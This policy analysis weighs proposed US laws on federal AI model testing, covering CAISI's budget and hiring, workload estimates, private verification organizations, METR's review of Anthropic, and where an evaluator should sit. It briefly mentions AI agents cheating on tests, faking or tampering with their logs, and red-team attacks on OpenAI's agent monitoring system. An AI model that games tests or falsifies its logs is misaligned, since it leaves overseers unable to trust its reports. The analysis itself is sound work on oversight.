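The figures for H.R. 9363 are from the text as first posted, and the committee that approved the bill in June seems not to have changed them. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove the limit of 15 experts, then withdrew both. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but worried about the bill's chances. Obernolte conceded that nobody yet knew how much money CAISI needed or how many experts it should have.

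Even if Congress authorized $100 million, it could appropriate $10 million again. Congress can also fund an office whose founding law names no sum, so the new under secretary could eventually receive money even though the FRONTIER Act names none. But the office would have to compete for money in the next spending bill while its first deadlines were already running. The bill requires three sets of regulations and the incident channel within 180 days.

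Fees could protect an agency from this. The draft in the U.S. House of Representatives let CAISI charge licensed auditors and large developers for its work and spend the money without a further vote in Congress. If ten developers shared a $28 million budget equally, each would pay $2.8 million a year. A company that barely qualifies as very large under the FRONTIER Act spends that much on AI in about seven hours. Although the companies would be paying the agency that examines them, CAISI would set the fees by public regulation, and a company couldn't stop paying because it disliked a finding.

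The FRONTIER Act's fees are much narrower, and the office that collects them might not get to keep the money. Federal fees go to the Treasury's general fund unless a law provides otherwise. The House bill directs the under secretary to charge enough to offset the cost of registration but creates no account for the fees.

Of the two bills still pending, H.R. 9363 would fund CAISI, while the FRONTIER Act would give most of the new reading to the under secretary. If both passed, two offices in the same department might recruit the same few people, with one office allowed to pay more.

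### Hiring takes more than a salary

Both H.R. 9363 and the draft would let the commerce secretary pay technical experts up to the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000, which is almost 50 percent above the usual federal ceiling. Both would also exempt these experts from the ordinary rules on appointing and classifying employees. That may help as much as the pay, because federal hiring has recently taken about 100 days on average, and a researcher with an offer from a company may not wait that long.

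NIST already has a similar power, limited to 15 people across the whole agency. The draft would have deleted this limit. The version of H.R. 9363 posted by the U.S. House of Representatives keeps the limit but gives CAISI a separate allowance of 15, so the center could perhaps use both allowances. Any other employees would be hired on ordinary terms. In the Senate, Young and Cantwell's bill, S. 3952, would extend NIST's authority through 2035, according to a summary on the unofficial site Congress.wiki. As of May 2026, the site showed no progress on the bill since its introduction in February.

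A ten-year extension of CAISI's legal authority could be worth more to a recruit than a higher salary. The draft would have ended that authority after three years. Someone who joined on the first day and waited eight months for a clearance would have had a little over two years of full work before the center needed a new law.

Top-secret clearances have often taken eight months or longer in recent years, and people who aren't US citizens generally can't get one. This excludes many researchers, because a large share of the leading ones in American laboratories were born abroad and some have not become citizens. CAISI does plenty of unclassified work that it can give new employees while they wait. But an office that had to open 180 days after a bill became law would have few newly cleared staff, unless it borrowed already cleared people from the NSA or the Energy Department's laboratories.

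Conflicts of interest mainly affect the most useful recruits. It is a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that affects their own finances. A researcher who leaves OpenAI with shares in the company usually has to sell them or avoid working on its models, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Ethics rules also generally bar new employees for a year from matters that involve a former employer, unless the agency makes an exception. If five companies build most of the models CAISI tests, a recruit from one of them can't work on the models he or she knows best, which make up about a fifth of the work.

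These rules are worth keeping, since outsiders would have good reason to distrust a test of an OpenAI model run by someone who owned part of the company. Giving the job to someone else is easy for an agency with 90 people but harder for one with 30, which may have only two people who know a given kind of test.

Agencies can also borrow staff. A 1970 law lets them take people from universities and some nonprofit groups for up to two years, with one extension, and the home institution can keep paying the salary. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, which could bring in experienced testers from UK AISI. Fellows can start quickly, but they also leave soon and take what they have learned about unreleased models with them. S. 3952 would add security rules for outside fellows.

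An agency's headcount includes new employees who are still being cleared and trained, so the shorter people stay, the more employees it needs to do the same work. If clearance and training take eight months and people stay for two years on average, each employee does 16 months of full work out of 24, and the agency needs 45 employees to have 30 fully at work. If they stay for four years, it needs 36.

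Recruits also like to know who will lead them, and CAISI has lacked a permanent director since July. An unnamed policy expert told Gold that the center needs a director well known enough to attract technical staff, and that "you have to be a missionary to do this job."

### An illustrative workload

Nobody knows the correct budget, as Obernolte said, but the text of the FRONTIER Act is specific enough for a rough estimate. If there are ten large developers, six of them very large, they and their auditors would produce 84 scheduled documents a year for the under secretary. The last two columns below are guesses at how many working days one person would need for a careful review.

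| Document | Number a year | Days each | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly summary of internal-use risks | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Compliance audit | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| Registration | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| IVO report | 12 | 15 | 180 |
| Developer's reply to an IVO report | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Total | 84 | | 800 |

Ten days of staff time for each quarterly summary would let two analysts spend a week each reading it, comparing it with the last one and questioning the company. If a person works about 200 days a year after holidays, leave and training, reviewing all the summaries takes four people.

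The estimate of four people depends on how thoroughly the staff review each document. One official could almost do the work alone by reading each document once and filing it. If the staff asked for the evidence behind each claim and checked it, as METR did with Anthropic's reports, a summary might take 40 days, an audit 60 and an IVO report 50. The office would then need about 15 people for the same 84 documents.

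The total also leaves out unscheduled filings and disputes. If each of the ten companies released four models a year and redacted a few lines in every transparency report, the unredacted copies would add 40 documents. IVOs must file an extra report within a week of finding that an earlier conclusion no longer holds. Disputes over redactions in IVO reports and companies' challenges to provisional emergency orders must each be settled within 30 days.

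Incidents and model tests would take far more time than the scheduled documents. The next table adds both to the workload under three sets of assumptions. The lean office gets 40 incident reports a year, spends five days on each, and runs ten model tests at 60 working days each. The middle office also gets 40 reports, but spends 15 days on each and runs 20 tests at 180 days each. The thorough office gets 200 reports, spends 15 days on each, and runs 30 tests at 300 days each.

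| Work | Lean | Middle | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled documents | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Incident reports | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Model tests | 3 | 18 | 45 |
| Building and repairing tests | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Regulations, licenses and legal work | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Managers and support (one for every five others) | 2 | 8 | 21 |
| Total staff | 12 | 48 | 126 |
| Yearly cost | $5 million | $22 million | $57 million |

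The cost estimate assumes $450,000 a person, including benefits, equipment, contractors and ordinary computing. NIST's request for CAISI implies a similar figure, at $28 million for perhaps 64 people. The $450,000 is probably too low for a center that does much classified work.

Each of these numbers could easily be wrong by half, but some affect staffing much more than others. If there were 20 large developers instead of ten, with the same share of very large ones, the middle office would need only four more reviewers. If it ran 40 tests instead of 20, it would need 18 more testers. A broad definition of an incident could add far more work than either change. If one as broad as that in the Great American AI Act draft brought in 2,000 reports a year, and each took five days, they would occupy 50 people.

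The FRONTIER Act doesn't require the government to test any models, so the under secretary could leave testing to CAISI. In the middle estimate, the rest of the work would take about 14 people and $6.5 million. That is a small sum for Congress, so the bill's lack of an authorized amount looks more like an oversight, or a way to avoid a fight over spending, than a judgment about cost.

H.R. 9363's $20 million would cover most of the cost of the middle office, but only if its staff did no other work. CAISI's current staff also assess Chinese models, write guidance and advise on federal purchases. The $100 million in the draft would pay for the thorough office and leave $43 million for computing, experiments with human volunteers and outside contracts.

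CAISI would need some spare capacity beyond what the yearly average requires, even if it looks wasteful in a quiet month, because rival companies often release models within days of each other. The 18 testers in the middle office could form two teams of nine, each taking four weeks per test, just inside the 30 days that the June executive order allows. The two teams could test 20 models a year if the models arrived at even intervals. But if three companies asked for tests in the same month, one model would have no team, and CAISI would have to test it late or test all three badly.

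### Would more money find the experts?

A common objection is that so few people can do this work that a bigger budget would leave more jobs unfilled. The pay gap partly supports this objection. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic advertised many research jobs with base salaries from about $300,000 to more than $450,000, plus shares that could be worth more than the salary. The vice president's salary is below that range. Congress can narrow the gap but is very unlikely to close it.

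But most of the 48 people in the middle estimate don't need to be qualified to train OpenAI's next model. The office would need lawyers, incident investigators, statisticians, biologists and software engineers, and the government already employs many of each. About 28 of the 48 would run or build tests, and perhaps half of those would need rare knowledge of frontier models. If so, H.R. 9363's limit of 15 is just about enough for the middle office but far too low for the thorough one, where 65 people would run or build tests.

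Some experts will take the pay cut. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and, before that, OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, became a senior adviser at the American center. A government tester can see unreleased models from several rival companies, which hardly anyone inside a single company can do. Some questions are also hard to work on outside government. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave Gold the example of testing whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

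Christiano has since left the center, however, which supports a weaker version of the objection, that CAISI can attract such people but has trouble keeping them. Money would help keep them only if they also had some assurance that their jobs will exist in three years and that their results will reach someone.

Another worry is that CAISI would hire its experts away from company safety teams or outside evaluators such as METR. The supply of these experts is nearly fixed in the short run, so a researcher who joins the government leaves a gap elsewhere. A rich company can fill that gap more easily than a federal agency can, but a nonprofit evaluator can't. If CAISI grew by hiring half of METR, it would add little to what anyone knows about the models.

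An agency can also pay for outside work instead of hiring permanent employees. A larger budget would allow more partnerships like CAISI's with Scale AI. But the agency needs some experts of its own to judge whether a contractor's tests are good, and many contractors also sell to the companies whose models they would be testing.

AI systems could do a growing share of the work. They can already read 84 documents in an afternoon, compare each summary with the previous one and flag claims that lack evidence. But if AI assistance halved the time for reviewing scheduled documents, the middle office would need only two fewer people. Halving the time for incidents and model tests as well would cut its staff from 48 to 33. The larger savings would come from using AI to help set up test environments and read the long records of what agents did, which testers now have to check for cheating.

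AI will help developers too. If it lets them release twice as many models and halves the time an office needs for each test, the office will need as many testers as before. Companies can also use AI to write longer reports with almost no effort, and those reports will take longer to read.

Choosing a model to do the review is also difficult. The best models belong to the companies under review, and Anthropic would reasonably object if CAISI gave Anthropic's confidential risk summaries to a model that OpenAI runs. CAISI could run an open-weight model on its own servers, but the strongest of those are Chinese and less capable than the companies' best models. Or it could run American companies' models inside a secure government system and never use a company's model to review that same company.

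Officials would still have to know how often the AI reviewer misses things. A model that checks test records for cheating might overlook tricks that another model came up with. The agency could plant known faults in some of the documents and records, and have people reread a random sample of the rest. If the reviewer found 45 of 50 planted faults, staff would have a rough measure of its reliability on faults of that kind, but not on kinds they hadn't planted.

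## Can private auditors do the work instead?

The FRONTIER Act deals with the shortage of government experts partly by making developers hire private ones. Large developers would need a compliance auditor, and very large ones would also need an independent verification organization (IVO).

Suppose a company's framework tells staff to give every new model a biology exam and to add safeguards if the model scores above 80 percent. The compliance auditor would check that staff gave the exam, recorded the score and added any required safeguards. The company could pass every such audit with a useless exam, whereas the IVO would check whether the exam can show that a model would help someone make a weapon.

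### The yearly audit

The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any important deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. That assessment covers whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Compliance auditors need "demonstrated competence" but not a license. That competence includes experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm that had worked with two such people might qualify.

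The first auditors may have little to examine, because developers must publish a framework and hire an auditor by the same date, a year after enactment. Unless a company published its framework early, useful evidence about compliance would probably not be available until the second year.

### How an IVO would work

To get a license, an applicant would send the under secretary a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them current, how it would check a developer's fixes, and who would do the work. Under the US House bill, the under secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate.

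The under secretary must revoke the license if an IVO loses its independence, departs from its plan in a way that impairs its work, or relies on methods that new technology has made obsolete. An IVO also loses its license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to document the problems they find.

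The bill leaves most tests of independence to regulations. These must require IVOs to disclose their funding and audit their own staff and leaders. But the bill doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income may come from one developer, or say how long a former OpenAI employee must wait before assessing OpenAI. It forbids developers to tie a compliance auditor's fee to the result but has no such ban for IVOs, so the under secretary would have to add one.

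Once hired, the IVO can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer may impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO must describe in its report any material limits on its access. The assessment covers models that only employees use as well as those on the market.

The IVO decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. Each report starts a month of correspondence:

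| Latest day after the developer receives the report | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The under secretary receives the same report |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO how it has responded, or will respond, to the recommended fixes |
| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate |
| 30 | The developer sends the under secretary a summary with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted report |

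If new information overturns an earlier conclusion, the IVO has seven days to file a supplemental report. The developer has seven days to reply, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion. If the IVO decides that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who can consider an emergency order.

A bad opinion has no automatic consequence unless there is an imminent risk. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for denying access or missing a report, but not for having inadequate safeguards. But the bill directs the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". That phrase might let officials require a fix, though a developer would probably argue in court that it is too brief to grant such a large power.

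The system would also start slowly. Developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the under secretary first licenses one with room for a client. The bill sets no deadline for that license. If the regulations took six months and the first license took another six, the first report might arrive two and a half years after enactment. If nobody qualified for a license, developers would never have to hire an IVO.

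Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO that had assessed the model only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion of property in the catastrophe couldn't sue, even if the IVO had lied. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

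There is a reasonable case for some immunity, because one lawsuit over a disaster could bankrupt a small nonprofit and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. Without protection, few organizations would apply for a license. But the threat of a lawsuit also makes auditors careful. Under the bill, an IVO would mainly fear losing its license. The bill prohibits IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting facts but sets no fine for doing so, although the general law against lying to the government could apply.

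The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs have licenses, how independent they are, whether they can meet demand, and what keeps others out of the market. The bill doesn't ask the GAO to judge the quality of the IVOs' assessments. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, probably before any IVO had finished an assessment.

### When do benefits outweigh a catastrophe?

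The IVO must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model will probably bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. An IVO would have to tell these two cases apart but, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, there is no past data to calibrate such a probability. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but trial results help them estimate both.

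The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. With $5 billion in benefits instead of $50 billion, the same model would fail even at a risk of 1 in 1,000. Smaller disasters hardly affect the sum. The Transportation Department has valued a prevented death at about $13 million when weighing safety rules, so an incident that killed 100 people would count as a loss of about $1.3 billion. Read literally, the bill would accept a model with $50 billion in benefits even if such an incident were certain, which the sponsors presumably didn't intend.

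It's also unclear which benefits count. If customers could get nearly the same help from a rival's safer model, the benefit of the more dangerous one is small, but the bill doesn't require the IVO to make that comparison. For an internal model, the main benefit may be faster AI research, which could also increase the risk. People who are good at testing a model's hacking skills have no special ability to forecast its economic value.

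The under secretary could make the standard more workable by setting minimum requirements for assessments. For example, a regulation could require specific safeguards for any model that passes a particular biology test. IVOs would then have something concrete to check, but government officials would have to make the hardest judgment themselves.

### What changed from the June draft

The Great American AI Act draft gave both jobs to IVOs. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, an IVO would have reviewed compliance and adequacy at least twice a year at every developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company with steady revenue of $1 billion a year would have needed an IVO under the draft, but would need only a compliance auditor under the FRONTIER Act because its revenue over three years would be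 below $5 billion.

More firms can check whether a company followed its written procedures than can judge a test for biological weapons, so splitting the two jobs saves the scarcer experts for the harder one.

Moving licensing authority away from CAISI is harder to defend. The draft would have had CAISI license the IVOs, Cybersecurity Dive reported. CAISI's staff test models themselves, so they have some idea which methods work. The FRONTIER Act instead gives that authority to the under secretary, without providing any testers.

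### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has already done work much like an IVO's. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data.

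METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate relies mainly on an index of test scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

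These figures are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

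Even so, the review revealed that Anthropic was less certain in its private report than in its public one about how much AI was speeding up its research, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private report was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

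METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. The FRONTIER Act's two checks could likewise give different answers about one model, with an IVO finding the risk acceptable and a compliance auditor finding that the company had missed its own warning sign.

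Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the redactions removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason to withhold it, and arguably a safety reason too, but outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the case.

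An IVO would have an advantage over METR because the under secretary would get its full report as soon as the developer did. METR had to negotiate what it could disclose, and it wants to be invited back. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR acknowledged that relying on its relationships with them had shaped its process and how it pushed back on redactions. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR wrote that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. A legal right of access would make an auditor less dependent on good relations with developers, but it would not help much against gaming, because a dishonest company can grant access and still mislead the auditor.

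### The White House Accord

Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors without waiting for Congress. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* said the White House was considering turning it into binding rules.

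The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. They then agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

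Under these deadlines, a company could hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit. The companies' internal standards may also differ, so a clean audit at Meta might not mean the same thing as one at Google. Still, the accord could produce audits years before an IVO system would. It will also show how many qualified auditors there are, since six companies are looking for them at once.

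### Who pays the verifier?

Private verifiers can avoid many of CAISI's hiring problems. They can pay more than a federal salary and recruit people who aren't citizens, at least for unclassified work, and an IVO may subcontract part of an assessment to specialists. They can also raise money quickly. METR received about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. That is more than six times CAISI's funding for 2026, though donors may pay it over several years.

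Small private teams have found faults in AI companies' systems. According to METR's updates, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. Fathom wants to make such outside checks routine and has called the FRONTIER Act the most complete federal framework yet for third-party verification (Fathom, 2026).

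But METR's record is weak evidence about verifiers that depend on their clients for income. Anthropic didn't pay for METR's November assessment, so METR had no fee to lose by criticizing the company. An IVO would probably have a fee to lose, because the developer chooses and retains it. A developer that disliked a harsh report could look for a more lenient IVO the following year.

Accounting has long had this problem. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it failed to stop the accounting fraud that destroyed Enron a year later. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Such records matter because AI agents can fake their logs,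 as those that attacked Hugging Face did, and an auditor may not arrive until months later.

Changing who pays auditors can help, according to a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan gave some factories randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and whose work other inspectors sometimes rechecked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

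Congress could do something similar by having developers pay into a fund and letting the under secretary assign the IVOs. The FRONTIER Act's conflict-of-interest rules might not be broad enough to allow this, because the bill requires the developer to retain its own IVO. Random assignment also requires several IVOs that can do the same job, and there may not be enough.

METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time on one question at one company. If IVOs spent that long on each of six subjects, such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and reported twice a year on each of six very large developers, they would need about 50 experts, well more than CAISI's whole staff. Later reports might take less time because IVOs could reuse their tests. IVOs would also recruit many of the same people as CAISI and the developers.

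If only two IVOs qualified, the under secretary would also find it hard to punish either of them, and both would know it. Revoking one license could leave three of the largest developers without a verifier, and the remaining IVO might not have the staff to take them on.

Every private organization with access to several companies' secrets is also another target. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models, and attackers later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. An IVO would need security close to that of the developers it assesses, which would raise its costs and make it harder for small organizations to compete.

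### Would licensing still need government experts?

Even with private auditors, the government would need technical staff, because the under secretary has to judge every applicant's methods. Suppose one applicant plans to measure biological risk by giving the model an exam, and another by running an experiment in which volunteers try laboratory tasks with and without the model. The exam is much cheaper and would let the auditor report sooner. To decide whether it is adequate, an official would have to know how well exam scores predict how much the model helps people in a laboratory, which specialists still dispute.

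The bill lets the under secretary form expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licenses. This would help with subjects that come up rarely, such as radiological weapons. But many of the best panelists would have worked for a developer or might want to work for an IVO. Someone in the government also has to choose the panelists and decide what to do when they disagree.

Revoking a license takes even more expertise than granting one. The under secretary would have to show that a model the IVO had approved lacked adequate safeguards, preferably before it caused a disaster. One way to check is to order another IVO to repeat the assessment, which the bill seems to allow. But if the two IVOs disagreed, an official would still have to work out which was right.

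Private verifiers could reduce the number of experts the government needs. If officials fully repeated two of the 12 assessments a year, at the same rate of work, they would need about eight people, plus a few to examine license applications. The total is roughly a quarter of the 50 people who would do the assessments. Hiring them would still be hard for an office with no authorized budget, and it would have to start early because the licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment.

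The government would also have to run the tests that depend on classified knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons. The under secretary could leave those tests to CAISI or the Energy Department's laboratories while IVOs examined the company's security, monitoring and management. That work requires long access to the company's staff and records but less classified information.

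## Where should the evaluator sit, and who should see its findings?

The department that houses the government's testers affects which secrets they can see, who can fire their director and who reads their results. Members of Congress and administration officials have considered at least six homes:

| Possible home | Expertise | Handling of secrets | Power over developers | Distance from politics |
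|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Measurement; CAISI's existing staff | Mostly unclassified work | None | Some, but the commerce secretary is in charge |
| New Commerce office | Would have to hire it | Would have to build it | Could write rules and license auditors | Little if the secretary picks its head |
| Energy Department | Weapons science, supercomputers | Strong | Could block releases under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Little; a cabinet secretary is in charge |
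| NSA | Hacking | Strongest | None under the June order | Some, but with little public scrutiny |
| White House | Few testers | Strong | Depends on the president's powers | None |
| Independent agency | Would have to hire it | Would have to build it | Whatever Congress gives it | Potentially the most, but now in legal doubt |

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would keep CAISI in NIST. Much of the industry also sees CAISI as the natural place to bring a model, according to Gold, and NIST's lack of regulatory power contributes to that view. The main objection is that NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth. Transformer noted that this goal could sometimes conflict with CAISI's concern for safety.

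A new Commerce office would rank higher but have the same conflict. The Great American AI Act draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST but kept it in Commerce, whereas the FRONTIER Act leaves it in NIST and creates a separate under secretary. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) had already proposed an under secretary for AI safety and a safety review office.

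Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would put the evaluator in the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest computers. Transformer reported that some lawmakers in the House Science Committee's discussions have also considered Energy, the Pentagon and the State Department. Energy would be the best place to test whether a model helps someone make a nuclear weapon, but its weapons knowledge would be less useful for judging whether an AI agent might tamper with its own logs. Energy also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be testing its partners' products.

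Some administration officials want to route tests through the NSA. Others told Gold that only CAISI has the right staff and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign networks and may find a model's new hacking ability useful as well as dangerous. A civilian agency might want to warn hospitals about a technique that the NSA would rather keep secret. The government already has a process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws it discovers, and several agencies take part so that the NSA doesn't decide alone.

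Gold's sources had also heard suggestions of moving CAISI into the White House. An office there could get an alarming result to the president within the hour. But its staff would work beside the people most worried about the political effects of a bad result, and Congress often struggles to get testimony from White House advisers.

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework for AI legislation called for an independent body to license advanced models, but their bill two years later gave the testing to the Department of Energy. Congress could design an independent agency for this one job, but it would start without laboratories, staff with security clearances or relationships with developers.

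No single agency has all the expertise, so splitting the tests makes sense. CAISI could run the unclassified tests, while the Department of Energy's laboratories and the NSA could run those that need classified knowledge. One office would still have to combine the results into a single judgment, and it would need the most protection from pressure.

### How Congress made crash investigators independent

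The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transportation accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It can't ground a plane or write a safety rule. Congress created it inside the Transportation Department in 1967, then made it a separate agency through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. Investigators often have to criticize the department's regulators. For example, the board's report on the 1974 TWA crash near Dulles airport listed a failure by the Federal Aviation Administration as a contributing factor. The agency had known for several years that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's terminology but hadn't fixed the problem.

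The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By statute, the president may remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The board must send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, and no other agency may demand to review it first. This makes it harder for an administration to hide that it is underfunding the board.

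The NTSB can issue subpoenas, enter accident sites and take custody of wreckage, whereas CAISI has to ask for evidence. Airlines and manufacturers help establish the facts because they know the equipment best, but they don't take part in the board's analysis. People suing for damages can't use the board's report as evidence, which removes one reason for a company to obstruct the investigation. An AI investigator could work in a similar way, with OpenAI's engineers helping to reconstruct what their agents did and government staff then deciding why it happened.

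Some of the NTSB's design would be excessive for AI. The NTSB has around 400 employees, so it can support a five-member board. Five presidential appointees would be too many to supervise CAISI's 30 testers, and a single director with a fixed term would probably be enough.

### Can Congress still stop a president from firing an evaluator?

On May 5, 2025, NTSB vice chair Alvin Brown got a brief email from the White House ending his service immediately. It gave no reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump* entry. Fortune (2025) reported that experts couldn't remember anyone being fired from the board before. Brown is a Democrat, but the next member fired, Todd Inman, was a Republican. Inman denied White House allegations against him and called his removal in March 2026 a "political hit job" (Fortune, 2026). The two firings left the board with three members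 until the Senate confirmed a new one.

Brown sued. While his case was pending, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Congress could not stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent on which many independent agencies relied. The majority reasoned that voters hold the president responsible for how officials use executive power, so the president must be able to dismiss those officials.

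That argument has some force for AI, because voters should know whom to blame if the government suspends a model that millions of people use. It is less persuasive for a test result, because whether a model broke into the network doesn't depend on who is president.

The Court declined to decide the status of the Federal Reserve. It also left open a possible exception for powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which it noted may merely help Congress legislate. The NTSB looked like a good candidate for that exception, and Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025) argued that its board members don't exercise substantial executive power. But on October 31, 2026, Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed the case, holding that board members exercise executive power and that Congress can't shield them from removal.

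A law that gave an AI safety board the NTSB's terms and removal limits would copy protections that a court has just refused to enforce, though a higher court could disagree.

Congress may have more room to protect lower-level officials from removal. The Constitution lets it give department heads the power to appoint "inferior" officers, who work under a more senior official. In an 1886 case about a Navy cadet engineer, the Supreme Court held that Congress may also limit the removal of officers appointed this way. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) discusses the first ruling on that precedent since *Slaughter*. The administration had fired Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and a district judge held that the 1886 rule still protected her. The administration argues that the rule covers only officers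 with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. The Supreme Court may soon have to resolve the dispute.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation. That removes a public check on who gets the job, but it may also allow Congress to say that the secretary can fire the under secretary only for cause. An official whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent would have a weaker claim to that protection. Congress may therefore have to choose between Senate confirmation and protection from removal.

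But the under secretary would write regulations and license auditors, which is plainly policymaking. A CAISI director with no regulatory power would have a better claim under the administration's narrow reading, and might not count as an officer at all. Comans supervised about 450 people and a budget of roughly $45 billion, yet Baker and colleagues found it a close question whether she was an officer, because most of her work was managerial or advisory.

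Baker and colleagues point out that an inferior officer has a superior who can overrule the officer's decisions. A secretary who couldn't fire the director could therefore still order a softer conclusion. To guard against this, Congress could require the department to send it the director's original text along with any revision.

Lawsuits are also slow. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reported in early December that another removal case could go ahead. According to Democracy Forward, Brown's term was due to end on December 31, 2026, so even if he won on appeal, he would have little or no time left to serve.

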